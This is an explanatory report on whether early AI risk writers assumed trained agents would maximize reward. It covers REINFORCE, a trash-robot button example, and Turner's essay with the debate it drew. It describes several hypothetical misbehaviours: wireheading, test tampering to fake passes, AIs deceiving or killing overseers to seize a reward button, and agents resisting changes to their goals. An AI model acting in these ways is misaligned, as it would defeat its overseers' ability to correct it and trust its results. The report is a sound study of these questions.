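# Did early AI risk thinkers assume that trained agents would maximize reward?

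## Reward, utility and what it means to maximize either

In reinforcement learning, an AI system acts, a person or program scores the action with a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. In July 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that a system trained this way need not pursue the reward itself, and that much reasoning about AI risk had assumed it would. In this report, "early AI risk thinkers" means those who wrote about the dangers of advanced AI between about 2000 and 2019: Eliezer Yudkowsky and the circle around what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and, towards the end of the period, a growing number of machine learning researchers.

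Whether early AI risk thinkers assumed that trained agents would maximize reward depends a good deal on what "maximize reward" means. The phrase has several meanings, and a writer can assume that agents will maximize reward in one sense without assuming it in the others.

### Reward, return, policy, utility

A reward is a number that a reinforcement learning system receives after an action. Designers choose the rule that sets it. A chess program might get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example closer to current practice, in which a language model writes a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. A program runs the function on a few inputs with known answers, and the reward is 1 if every answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

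The return adds up the rewards over a stretch of time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

An agent's return is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the first reward, R₂ is the second, and γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 on the third step adds 0.81 to the return. When theorists describe an agent as maximizing reward, they nearly always mean that it maximizes expected return, so it may do best by going a long time without reward to get more later.

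A policy is the rule the system uses to pick actions. It is written π(a | s), which is the probability of taking action a in situation s. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes it by changing the network's weights.

A utility function, a concept from decision theory, assigns a number to each outcome, and an agent that has one acts to make that number as high as possible. Utility is easy to confuse with reward because both are numbers and higher is better. But a reward is an event that arrives at a certain time, through a channel that something can interfere with, whereas a utility function ranks states of the world, including states the agent will never observe. People who buy life insurance, for example, care about what happens after they die.

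Designers often treat reward and utility as interchangeable, and under certain conditions they can. The general idea is called the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be well described as the maximization of expected cumulative reward. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) draw on an earlier analysis by Michael Bowling and colleagues to set out when this holds. If a goal is a preference over outcomes, a reward function can express it if and only if the preference satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms (the classical conditions for representing preferences by expected utility) and a fifth condition about timing. One axiom, completeness, requires a ranking of any two outcomes, which excludes anyone who finds a walk on the beach and a good breakfast incomparable. Another rules out some ordinary attitudes to risk.

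The result concerns what a designer can write down as a reward. It does not show what a system will pursue after training on that reward, which also requires looking at where the system uses the reward.

### Two places where reward can enter

An agent can use reward when it decides what to do. A planner has a model of its environment that predicts what will follow from each action, including reward. It runs candidate sequences of actions through the model, adds up the predicted rewards and carries out the sequence with the highest total. AIXI, a mathematical idealization of a general agent, chooses this way. Such agents literally maximize predicted reward. If a planner turns left, the full explanation is that turning left had the highest predicted total reward.

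Reward can also enter between decisions, when training changes the policy. The classic method is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, presented for neural networks that choose their outputs partly at random. The network acts, a reward comes back, and each weight changes by

Δw = α (r − b) e

Here w is one weight, Δw is the change in it, and the learning rate α is a positive number that scales the change. The reward r is compared with a baseline b, such as an average of recent rewards. The action just taken becomes more likely if r is above b and less likely if r is below it. Williams called e the characteristic eligibility. It is the derivative, with respect to w, of the logarithm of the probability of the action taken, so it measures how strongly a small increase in w would raise or lower the chance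 of taking the same action again.

In this formula r is a multiplier. The network's action fixes the line along which the weights can move, and r determines the direction and distance they move along it. The formula doesn't give r to the network as an input or require the network to predict it. Proximal policy optimization, the best known of the later methods for training language models, adds refinements but keeps this arrangement. In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Ringer (2022) describes the modern routine as one in which the model itself never "gets" reward. The model acts through a batch of episodes, a reward function scores them, and gradient descent then changes the parameters to make the good actions more likely next time.

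Still, Williams proved that the procedure's average update never points in a direction that reduces expected reward. If every weight has the same learning rate α, the average update equals α times the gradient of expected reward.

Many systems combine the two arrangements. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searched ahead at every move as a planner does, but it evaluated the positions it reached with a learned value function, a network trained to predict the game's result. Such a search maximizes the network's estimate, which tracks the reward only as closely as training has made it.

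### A robot, a bin and a button

Suppose a robot that sees a piece of trash can either put it in the bin or wander off. Whenever trash goes into the bin, a supervisor presses a button that sends a reward of 1. The policy has a single weight w, and the probability of binning the trash is p = 1/(1 + exp(−w)). Williams derived the eligibility for this type of unit. Here it is y − p, where y is 1 if the robot binned the trash and 0 if it wandered off.

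Start at w = 0, so that p is 0.5. To keep the arithmetic simple let α be 1, far larger than anyone would use, and let b be 0. The robot happens to bin the trash. The eligibility is 1 − 0.5, and so

Δw = 1 × (1 − 0) × 0.5 = 0.5

The weight is now 0.5, and the probability of binning has risen from 0.50 to 0.62. If the robot had wandered off instead, the reward would have been 0 and the weight would not have changed. The two cases were equally likely, so the average change is 0.25, which is also the slope of expected reward at w = 0, as Williams's theorem requires. With a baseline of 0.5, the change would have been +0.25 in either case, because the reward for wandering would fall below the baseline and make wandering less likely. The baseline leaves the average change the same but reduces the effect of chance.

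The calculation doesn't include the button, but we can add pressing it as a third action, with an initial probability of 0.9 percent and the rest split evenly between binning and wandering. Each action now has its own weight, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that weight, while α and b stay at 1 and 0. One rewarded binning raises the probability of binning from about 50 to 73 percent and lowers that of pressing the button to 0.8 percent, so earning a reward has made the robot slightly less likely to seize the source of rewards.

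The opposite happens if the robot presses the button by chance at the outset. The same formula then raises the probability of pressing from 0.9 to 3.9 percent, and a second press raises it to 15 percent. REINFORCE strengthens whatever came before the reward, so what the robot learns depends heavily on which actions it happens to try. In a real network, actions also share weights, so an update can change the probability of actions the robot has never taken, in ways this toy example leaves out.

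A planner with the same reward doesn't need such an accident. If it looks ten steps ahead and each piece of trash takes five steps to find and bin, cleaning brings rewards at steps 5 and 10, for a return of 2, or 1.04 with γ at 0.9. No plan does better while a locked door stands between the planner and the button. Once the door is unlocked, the robot can reach the button in two steps and press it for the remaining eight, for a return of 8, or 4.61 with the discount. If the planner's model correctly represents the button as the thing that sends the reward, the planner heads for it at the first opportunity, even though it has never pressed one before.

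If we replace the reward with a utility function that counts pieces of trash in the bin and leave the rest of the planner unchanged, cleaning scores 2 and pressing the button scores 0. The robot therefore keeps cleaning, even with the door open.

### Optimized by, optimizing for, optimal for

Everyday speech would describe nearly all of these robots as maximizing reward. Three phrases keep them apart.

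A policy is optimized by reward if training used reward to shape it, as is the case for any policy trained with REINFORCE. This describes the policy's history and implies very little about its goals. In *Utility ≠ Reward*, an essay about goals that arise inside trained systems, Mikulik (2019) gives the example of a bottle cap, which doesn't pursue any goal even though people have thoroughly optimized it for a purpose.

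A policy is optimizing for reward if it picks actions because they will bring reward, which is a fact about how the policy works now. From here on, "reward maximizer" will mean an agent that picks actions for this reason and that chooses reward over the task when it can't have both. The planner at the unlocked door fits this definition, but there is no sign that the robot whose binning went from 50 to 73 percent does.

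Mikulik illustrates the gap with a maze. Training rewards an agent for reaching the exit door, which is always red. The experimenter then freezes the policy and moves it to mazes with blue exits and red objects. The agent might still find the exits, or it might break down and walk into walls. It might also navigate competently to the red objects. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things could have earned identical rewards throughout training, so no one can tell from the rewards which one training produced.

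Mikulik also draws a stronger conclusion, which goes too far, that reward cannot be the policy's objective because the policy makes each decision without seeing the reward signal. Mikulik writes that "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to", but people often pursue such things, including posthumous fame. A policy that has come to represent the fact that certain actions lead to reward could act on that representation without ever receiving r as an input. The REINFORCE formula shows only that training on reward does not automatically produce a reward-seeking policy. Whether training produces one anyway is a factual question, and the answer may differ between a small maze agent and a language model that has read about reinforcement learning.

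A policy is optimal for reward if no other policy has a higher expected return. The definition does not depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so a robot that bins trash purely out of habit could be optimal for reward while the button is locked away. If the door is open, the optimal policy presses the button, but a well-trained robot may not end up doing so, because training often fails to reach the optimum. In the simulations that Williams reports, algorithms of this family tend to settle on local optima, which are policies that no small change improves, even though a better policy exists. In a simple two-action version, the learner is certain to end up always choosing one action. Each update moves it towards the better action on average, but there is always some chance that it ends with the worse one. Williams compares this to a random walk between two absorbing barriers, which can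 end at either barrier even if it drifts towards one of them.

Some methods are guaranteed to reach the optimum. The best known is Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation and then picks the best. For the simple form of Q-learning, which keeps a table entry for every pair of action and situation, the proof requires the learner to keep trying every action in every situation indefinitely. A robot in a real building cannot do that, because some actions would wreck it.

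Much of the confusion comes from the word "agent", which can refer to the learning algorithm and its policy together or to the policy alone. Designers give the learning algorithm its target, expected reward. The policy's target, if it has one, is whatever its choices steer towards, which nobody specified. A standard textbook passage that Abel and colleagues quote describes a reinforcement learning agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". This is a fair description of the learning algorithm, but as a description of the policy it is a prediction that might be false. *Two Notions of a Goal* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that learning and choosing actions are cleanly separated in a system whose training stops at some date, because the policy goes on choosing actions after deployment but learning has ended. In an agent that keeps learning, as people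 do, both processes run at once, so it is harder to tell which one a remark about "what the agent is optimizing" refers to.

### Wireheading and specification gaming

The planner's behaviour at the button is called wireheading, which means an agent seizing or faking its own reward signal instead of doing the task. The word alludes to wires that stimulate the brain's pleasure centres.

Specification gaming is a broader idea. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their examples are King Midas, whose food turned to gold after he asked that everything he touched do so, and a student who copies someone else's homework. A trash robot would be gaming its specification if it tipped the bin over and put the same trash back in. The supervisor would press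 the button in good faith and the signal would work as designed, but the room would be no cleaner.

The Fibonacci exercise shows the same contrast in software. A model might write a function that returns the right answers for the tested inputs and nonsense for every other number, which is specification gaming. Or it might alter the testing program to report a pass whatever the function does, which is wireheading because the model has interfered with the process that produces the reward. Both score well through a solution that nobody intended, and the border between them is not sharp, since anyone who takes "a high signal" to be the specification can count wireheading as specification gaming.

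Neither behaviour shows whether a policy is a reward maximizer. Suppose the robot pressed the button by chance early in training and REINFORCE turned this into a habit. It now wireheads all day and looks just like the planner. We could tell them apart by disconnecting the button, wiring the reward to a lever across the room, and letting the robot see the change. A reward maximizer would cross to the lever, while the robot with the habit would keep pressing the disconnected button, at least until further training changed it.

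## The charge, and the reply that it attacks a strawman

A robot that followed its reward from the button to the lever would be a reward maximizer. Turner thought that ordinary reinforcement learning was unlikely to produce one, and that many people had expected it to. Most of Turner's essay is about how training works. The disputed part, about what other people believed, takes up a few sentences, some footnotes and a short appendix.

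### Turner's claims about reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) forecast that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents whose main and final concern is their own reward signal. Turner also made the conceptual point that a reward function is not a kind of utility function. Turner thought most practitioners treat a reward of 1 for binning trash as a statement of how good it is to have the trash binned. Turner preferred to see reward as something that "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and would judge it by the habits of thought it leaves behind. A researcher could accept the forecast but reject the conceptual point, calling reward "the objective" while expecting the trained agent to pursue something else.

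The case for the forecast starts with an example. When you eat pizza with friends, the taste triggers a reward in your brain, which then strengthens the thoughts that led you to take the bite, such as that the shop is close by or that it will be fun to see your friends. Hardly any of these thoughts are about reward. If you had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, your brain would have strengthened that thought too, and with enough repetition you might become a person who acts for the sake of reward. Turner accepted that this can happen, but it is only one way values can form, and it is most likely in an agent that already acts for reward.

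Turner then retold the story of a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever trash goes into the bin, replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". Suppose the robot works out that pressing the button would make it more inclined to press it again. Turner asked why the robot should want that, since its training has strengthened thoughts about trash and not about updates. A robot that cares about trash even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would change the robot's values and the trash would stay on the floor.

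Turner argued that although training selects for high reward, it does not follow that it selects for agents that want high reward. His example was evolution, which selected for inclusive genetic fitness (the spread of an organism's genes through itself and its relatives) but did not produce creatures that pursue it. Training also selects, just as strongly, for whatever goes along with reward during training, such as the color red in Mikulik's maze, where the exits were always red.

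Turner qualified this forecast. Turner agreed that AIXI would seize its reward channel, but knew of no real training method that produces anything close to AIXI. Some people do care about reward for its own sake, and Turner expected trained agents to care about it too, but as a weaker, secondary value. An accidental press of the button early in training can become a habit, so Turner advised keeping the button out of reach until the AI can foresee the consequences of pressing it. Turner also acknowledged not having analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model, which is how developers now train chatbots. A note added in September 2023 limits the argument to policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and proximal policy optimization.

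How controversial the claim is depends on how strongly it is stated. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a reply on LessWrong, narrows the essay to the claim that running a policy trained with current methods does not necessarily give you a system that acts to maximize the reward function, and finds this version more obvious and somewhat less interesting. Turner's wording moves between this modest claim and the much bolder forecast. Readers who already accept the modest claim will therefore take the essay for a truism. It is also possible to dispute the forecast without being confused about what reward is.

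### Whom the essay accuses

Turner wrote that "many people" seemed to expect very capable policies to be reward maximizers, and concluded that any reasoning based on that premise is "suspect until otherwise supported". He also concluded that wireheading had never been a likely problem for agents trained this way, unless there was a specific explanation of how it would arise, and that researchers should stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximize.

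The essay's footnote to "many people" names only Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. Their textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* supplies the essay's epigraph, which defines the field as learning "to maximize a numerical reward signal". An appendix quotes two more works from the top of a Google Scholar search, a survey of the field and an article that discusses how animals learn. The survey describes the agent's job as finding a policy that maximizes some long-run measure of reinforcement. But an agent that finds a policy is a learning algorithm, so the quotation doesn't show what the survey assumes about how the policy behaves once the algorithm has found it.

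Turner did not quote any AI risk writer as holding the premise. The one alignment researcher quoted on the matter, Steven Byrnes, had already complained that even experts "sometimes sloppily talk" as if agents made plans to maximize future reward. Turner thought this was too kind and argued that people actually believed it, admitting to having made the same mistake despite a doctorate in reinforcement learning theory. In footnotes, Turner acknowledged having met several alignment researchers who already understood the point, and credited *Utility ≠ Reward* with the distinction between being optimized by reward and optimizing for it.

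Some of the vagueness was deliberate. In the comments, Turner mentioned having considered listing disagreements with a recent post by Ajeya Cotra, which described how training might lead to an AI takeover. Turner decided against it, fearing that people would get defensive if told outright how they had been reasoning wrongly. That may have been tactful, but it left readers with no specific text to check the accusation against.

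### Three readings of the charge

The definitional reading, as this report will call it, is that writers took reinforcement learning agents to maximize reward by definition. We would expect a writer who believed this to go from "developers trained this system by reinforcement learning" to "this system will seek reward" without giving a reason, and to be astonished that anyone could doubt it. A passage about AIXI would not be evidence for this reading, because AIXI does maximize reward by definition.

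On the predictive reading, writers forecast that training would produce reward maximizers. Evidence for this reading would be a passage that makes this forecast about trained systems and gives some reason for it, such as that training favours agents that understand where their reward comes from. A writer who made this forecast may have been wrong without being confused. An explicit denial elsewhere in the same writer's work would count heavily against this reading.

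The working-assumption reading is that writers recognized the premise was false when asked, but otherwise reasoned as if it were true. This reading is the hardest to test, because a writer's denial doesn't refute it. The evidence must include both a statement showing that the writer understood the point and an argument by the same writer that fails without the premise. A researcher's conduct can also count as evidence, for example if they predict that a certain training run will produce a reward-seeker and withdraw the prediction when challenged. If someone writes that an agent "wants reward", but the argument works equally well for an agent that wants something correlated with reward, the phrase was shorthand and isn't enough evidence.

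None of the readings gains support from a writer who merely supposes, for the sake of argument, that an agent maximizes reward.

Turner has made the charge in all three forms. His line about what many people expect is the predictive form, and his complaint that textbooks assert the claim with little or no evidence is closer to the definitional form. The working-assumption form appeared in the comments, after other researchers objected.

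### The exchange under the essay

Richard Ngo recognized the point as one he had tried to make in his introductory series, *AGI Safety from First Principles*. But he thought Turner had put it far too strongly and that fewer people had made the mistake than Turner supposed, even within reinforcement learning. Ngo objected that declaring all reasoning from the premise suspect assumes that people had used the premise in the mistaken way. He suggested looking first for ways to read their statements as consistent with Turner's insight. He did admit that "past Richard" had been among those who got it wrong.

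Turner denied that reward magically produces thoughts about reward and then reinforces them, in a passage that Ngo called "very strawmanny". Ngo answered that a sufficiently capable policy will think about reward anyway, because it will understand machine learning and its own situation. The open question is whether it comes to want reward for its own sake. Turner agreed that the policy would have such thoughts and changed "magically" to "automatically".

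Turner put forward one text in this exchange as a plain case of the error, the 2021 paper *Reward is Enough*. In it, David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued that the objective of maximizing reward is enough to drive most of the abilities we associate with intelligence. Turner used the paper's reception as a public test of what the field believed. If reinforcement learning researchers understood the point, Turner reasoned, some of them would have objected to the paper, but fifteen minutes of searching turned up nobody who had. Ngo replied that the paper's summary was compatible with Turner's own view, since reward can drive a system towards intelligent behaviour whether or not the system wants it. He compared Turner to someone who learns that humans don't pursue genetic fitness and concludes that biologists are wrong to say evolution optimizes for it. Turner reread the paper, found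 it "much less egregious" than before, and provisionally withdrew the comment, while still thinking that its authors miss the key points.

Two people who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on goals that arise inside trained systems, said it had made the essay's point first. One of them, Chris van Merwijk, thought the paper contained the basic conceptual point in full. Turner answered that the paper calls the reward function an "objective" throughout, and so misses half of the essay. Van Merwijk asked what difference the word makes once everyone agrees that reward affects a model only by reinforcing computations it already performs. The paper's account of deception, in which a model behaves well during training because it understands what training reinforces, would make no sense to anyone who didn't understand reward in this way.

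Evan Hubinger, the lead author, wrote that the paper was "extremely explicit" that nobody knows how to get an agent to optimize for a specified reward function. He denied that most alignment researchers had yet to understand this, but granted that "many alignment researchers used to be making this mistake". Van Merwijk said he was sometimes surprised by people who had read the paper and still found certain wireheading scenarios plausible, and that he had been correcting them for a while. These admissions from Turner's critics are better evidence for the charge than anything Turner had quoted, although neither critic named anyone or cited a text.

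Turner answered with cases from private conversation. One senior researcher, asked what a particular training scenario would produce, had explicitly made this kind of mistake and acknowledged it. Another respected researcher seemed to make the same mistake some time after discussing the essay with Turner. Turner guessed that alignment theorists would probably give the right answer when pressed but don't use it in their day-to-day theorizing. Turner also said that Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, regularly had to explain the essay's points. Another commenter reported explaining them a lot too, but thought that the listeners understood them and mostly hadn't applied them to other parts of their reasoning about alignment. This view is nearly identical to the working-assumption reading.

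Turner thought these weekly experiences settled the matter, regardless of what anyone had said in past posts. That is reasonable if the aim is to change how researchers think in 2022, but the experiences don't show what anyone assumed in 2005 or 2014. The researchers are also anonymous, and people who need correcting tend to be more memorable than people who don't.

Turner said that several comments from before July 2022 would count as contrary evidence if they clearly explained how reward shapes an agent's computations and came from people outside Turner's influence. Turner could recall one candidate, by Wei Dai. Later in the discussion, Turner reread *Utility ≠ Reward*, was "pleasantly surprised" by its treatment of the subject and its hedges, and became more confident that at least some thinkers had understood. Other things, which Turner did not specify, had made Turner less confident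 of this.

### A sentence from 2019

In a 2023 discussion of what alignment researchers had believed before 2020, one participant cited a 2019 blog post by Shah and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov, *Learning Preferences by Looking at the World*, as representative of the time. Turner objected to the post's claim that an AI trained with rewards will "only optimize features specified in the reward function" and so ignore anything the designer forgot to include.

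Shah agreed that this is not literally true but defended it as "a reasonable shorthand for the true thing". He thought he had probably understood the point when he wrote it, though he said it was hard to know what he had been thinking five years earlier. He was confident that he understood it by late 2021, when he was working on examples of trained systems that competently pursue the wrong goal. Almost every example had required the researchers to predict how a system would come to pursue something other than reward.

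Turner accepted this, and wrote that Shah was more likely than almost anyone else on the site to have understood early on. He narrowed his complaint to the sentence itself, which he considered incorrect and bound to give readers false beliefs. Shah disagreed with respect to machine learning researchers, who were the post's audience. But he took the worry more seriously than he would have a year earlier, because Turner had since pressed some machine learning researchers on the point and they had been slower to understand it than Shah expected.

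The sentence assumes that the agent will acquire the goal the designer wrote down, not that it will maximize reward. If the reward function specifies trash in the bin, an agent that optimizes that feature aims to get trash in the bin, and will do so for no reward rather than collect the reward without doing it. By Turner's own definition, it is not a reward maximizer. Turner also rejects the assumption that the agent will acquire the written goal, but that is a different mistake and leads to different worries, such as the agent breaking a vase that nobody thought to mention rather than seizing the reward button.

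Even people who say an AI will want reward may not mean it literally. In a later discussion on the same forum, one reader admitted saying all the time that reinforcement learning makes an AI want to get reward, but meant only that the AI does things an untampered reward function would score highly. The reader thought no one really believes AIs will care about literal reward. Another reader replied that it was pretty plausible that AIs would.

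Matthew Barnett, also in the 2023 discussion, said that people had made both of Turner's points by 2019, and cited his own post from that December. It describes a simple network, trained by reinforcement learning to find keys and open chests, that just moves towards the nearest key. Barnett argued that such a network applies a heuristic and optimizes hardly anything, including reward. He recalled that Shah had seemed to agree but many others had not, some insisting that even humans are roughly optimizers and others that AI would be different. His evidence partly supports each side, since the idea was in print by the end of 2019 but met resistance.

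### Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*

Another reader of that discussion asked how Turner's point differed from what Yudkowsky says about humans and genetic fitness. The question matters because in December 2025 Turner named Yudkowsky as one of the people who had made the mistake. Turner recalled that in 2022 prominent thinkers had confidently forecast doom on the basis of reward optimization, and seemed to assume that it would happen by the definition of reinforcement learning. Turner's example was *AGI Ruin*, a list of some forty reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone, hosted on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky published it in June 2022, a month before Turner's essay. The list postdates the early period, but Yudkowsky was that period's central figure, so it is a fair test of the charge. Items 16, 18 and 19 are the relevant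 ones.

In item 16, Yudkowsky discusses the loss function, the score that training tries to reduce, which acts like reward with the sign reversed. He argues that training hard on an exact loss function does not create an AI that represents it internally and keeps pursuing it in new environments. His example is humans, who don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness even though evolution optimized them for it. He considers this enough by itself to rule out whole categories of naive proposals. He is in effect denying the reward-maximizer premise, and he bases this on the same comparison with evolution that Turner would use a month later.

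In item 18, Yudkowsky argues that when people reward an AI for good behaviour, the reward signal is an unreliable guide to whether the behaviour was good, because an AI can also get high reward by deceiving the people or replacing them. An AGI that strongly optimized the signal would therefore kill us, he argues, "even if it ends up perfectly inner-aligned on that reward signal", meaning even if it has taken on that signal as its goal. He is only supposing that an AI would have this goal, since he has just argued that training won't produce it.

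In item 19 Yudkowsky generalizes the problem, saying that nobody knows how to use losses, rewards and sensory inputs to point an AI's goals at particular things in the world. "Insofar as the current paradigm works at all", he writes, it works only for goals that are direct functions of sense data and reward. He argues that a powerful enough AI with any such goal would have reason to kill everyone and keep control of its reward button forever. He also refers in passing to "whatever goal accidentally ends up being inner-optimized over", which suggests he doesn't think the goal is reward by definition.

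Together, the items form a dilemma. Either training fails to instil the goal it scores, as Yudkowsky expects, or it succeeds and instils a deadly one. The AI that seizes the button appears only in the second case. Turner read item 18 in much the same way in an earlier critique of the list, summarizing it as the claim that you are dead even if you solve inner alignment. He objected mainly that this is not a central difficulty, since designers don't need a signal that is safe to maximize.

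Turner has a stronger case on item 19, where Yudkowsky assumes that training, if it works, aligns an AI to its rewards or its senses. In the critique, Turner replied that reward strengthens whatever computations lead to it, which may well concern objects in the world. He argued that we know no better how to make an AI care about reward data than how to make it care about anything else, and added that Yudkowsky did not seem to deeply understand that reward is not the optimization target. The two do disagree here, and Yudkowsky's appeal to "on-paper design properties" does little to defend his view. Still, a claim about what successful training would look like is weaker than the premise, which is about what training will produce. Yudkowsky also notes in the same item that human goals ended up pointing, at least partly, at the outside world.

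Elsewhere in *AGI Ruin* Yudkowsky mocks the idea that a loss function is like a wish to a genie, which enough computing power will grant. Turner suspected that half of the joke was sincere, and that Yudkowsky does think of a loss function as a kind of wish, which seems right. In a remark that Turner quotes, Yudkowsky says that alignment would be easier if a loss function exactly captured what we want, but that it still would not be easy, because optimizing on the outside doesn't create good alignment on the inside. So he rejects Turner's conceptual point but agrees that training won't reliably give an agent the goal it is scored on. In the same remark he says that killing the humans and taking the reward button "will max reward". This describes which policy is optimal for reward, and it is true whatever the trained agent wants.

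If no AI ever wants reward, items 18 and 19 lose their worst case, but item 16 stands. So do item 17, that no one knows how to put a chosen inner property into a system or check that it is there, and item 21, that nothing in training corrects a goal that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. Yudkowsky would forecast catastrophe on those grounds alone. *AGI Ruin* therefore does not support the definitional or the predictive reading, and it offers the working-assumption reading at most one undefended step in item 19. Turner's recollection also needs a small correction about dates. The 2022 essay mentions neither Yudkowsky nor the list, and the separate critique took issue with both.

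### Yoshua Bengio's talk

A better candidate for the definitional reading is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of deep learning. In a retrospective on the essay, Turner wrote that Bengio gave a talk at an alignment workshop and presented it as a plain fact that reinforcement learning trains reward maximizers. According to Turner, Bengio was incredulous when he objected during questions, as we would expect of someone who thinks the claim is true by definition. The two talked afterwards, and Turner sent Bengio the essay, but Bengio disagreed with that too.

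A commenter suspected that Bengio and Turner were talking about different things. Bengio may have meant that the training procedure searches for a policy that maximizes reward, while Turner was denying that the resulting policy aims at reward, and both can be true. Turner was "pretty sure" that Bengio meant how trained policies behave outside the situations they were trained in. The next slide cited *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, by Michael Cohen and colleagues, which Turner describes as claiming that policies will maximize some kind of reward because that is the point of reinforcement learning. But Cohen and colleagues argue from a handful of stated assumptions, and a speaker who relies on such an argument is making a prediction, however confidently.

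Turner also reported that Bengio later seemed to back down, in a way that was hard to reconcile with the slides, which left Turner unsure what Bengio thought. In December 2025, Turner still cited Bengio for the claim that reinforcement learning leads to reward maximizers by definition. Bengio's public warnings about AI date mostly from 2023 onwards, so even if Turner heard him correctly, the episode is evidence about an eminent newcomer to the subject. The views of people who wrote about AI risk between 2000 and 2019 have to be judged from their own texts.

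## Early arguments that spoke of utility functions, not reward

In the best-known early arguments about AI risk, the agent already has a goal. The writers say little about how it got the goal, and when they do, they usually say that programmers put it there. They rarely mention training by reward. Turner's criticism therefore fits most of their work poorly, although a reader who took "utility" to mean "reward" could easily form the belief that Turner criticized.

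### Goals from the programmers

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, set out a design for a machine that would stay benevolent while it improved itself far beyond human ability. He considered AIs that make "real-world plans in pursuit of goals". Such an AI has a top-level goal, which he called a supergoal and described as "the wellspring of desirability within the goal system", and it wants everything else as a means to that goal. If it predicts that one state of affairs will lead to another that it wants, the first inherits some of the second's desirability, and loses it if the prediction changes. In a Friendly AI, the only supergoal is Friendliness, and even self-improvement is a subgoal.

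Yudkowsky illustrated this with an imaginary planet where two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents. A Friendly traffic controller would adopt that aim and treat which side to drive on as a question of fact.

The programmers supply the supergoal, but Yudkowsky didn't expect them to get it right the first time. He wanted the AI to be sensitive to what they intended, and imagined that a perfect one would do the friendly thing even if a programmer had described it wrongly. According to the Alignment Forum wiki's summary of *Creating Friendly AI*, the design includes a way for the AI to recover from errors in its supergoal. So Yudkowsky already saw that the goal people install might differ from the one they intend, and he hoped to correct this through the structure of the goal system.

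Yudkowsky also discussed an early version of a now familiar worry, in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, and it turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware, killing everyone. The AI's goal in this example comes from a request. At the time, he thought that such stories of machines granting wishes too literally were "mostly anthropomorphic", and that an AI that fully understood what people mean by "friendly" would know that this outcome wasn't friendly.

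The most famous example came two years later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). Bostrom described a superintelligence whose "sole goal is something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. He used the example to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. Later in the paper, he explained that a well-meaning team of programmers could "make a big mistake in designing its goal system" and create such a machine, which would then turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

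Bostrom argued that the machine would keep its goal because an agent whose top goal is X judges each option by its effect on X. Turning itself into an agent that wants Y would normally make X less likely, so the agent declines. Bostrom applied this only to a machine with "a definite, declarative goal-structure", and remarked that humans, with their competing drives, may not have a top goal. He thought the argument was a good reason to build a superintelligence with an explicit top goal, because a friendly one could then be relied on to stay friendly. He was recommending a design, and did not predict what any method of training would produce.

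In the January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goal system that shapes it has "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals". His main example is a mind that has almost all of our values but is never bored by repetition. It might find a single excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Yudkowsky did not say how the inheritance would work. His argument is about the content of the goal, and it applies whether the goal comes from code, from rewards or from a copied brain.

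### Omohundro's chess machine

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that sufficiently advanced AIs "of any design" will show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a lecture on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) defined an intelligent system as one "attempting to accomplish some goal by taking actions in the world". This definition applied whatever the goal was, and whether the system was a neural network or a theorem prover.

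Omohundro's running example is a robot that plays chess. In a 2007 paper, he had imagined its builders giving it the rules and the goal of playing well in a formal logical language. In the lecture, he allowed that builders might at first leave the goals implicit in an algorithm, but he thought the robot itself would then make them explicit. He reasoned that a system that can change its own software will expect its future versions to do so too, and that it has to state its present goals clearly to make sure those changes serve them. If the robot also plays checkers, it has to decide how much each game matters.

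Omohundro relied on a theorem from economics that an agent can be led to waste its resources unless it acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep driving in circles, using up time and energy. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to find and remove such weaknesses in itself, so he thought self-improvement would lead to a utility function even if nobody had written one at the start. He took for granted that the AI would already have the goal that this function expresses.

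According to *AI prediction case study 5*, an analysis on LessWrong, Omohundro's paper strongly supports the claim that a generic AI could develop these drives, but showing that it very likely would requires further assumptions. That seems right, and those assumptions may well concern where the AI's goal comes from.

Omohundro argued that an AI will protect its utility function. Suppose an agent loves books, and an arsonist wants to alter its utility function so that it loves burning them. The agent can foresee that it would then destroy what it now values, so it will go to great lengths to prevent the change. Omohundro allowed for unusual exceptions. An agent would change its utility function if that function placed more value on having a different one, and an agent short of memory might delete part of its utility function that it never expected to use. An agent might also add a desire for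 revenge and reveal it to its enemies to deter them.

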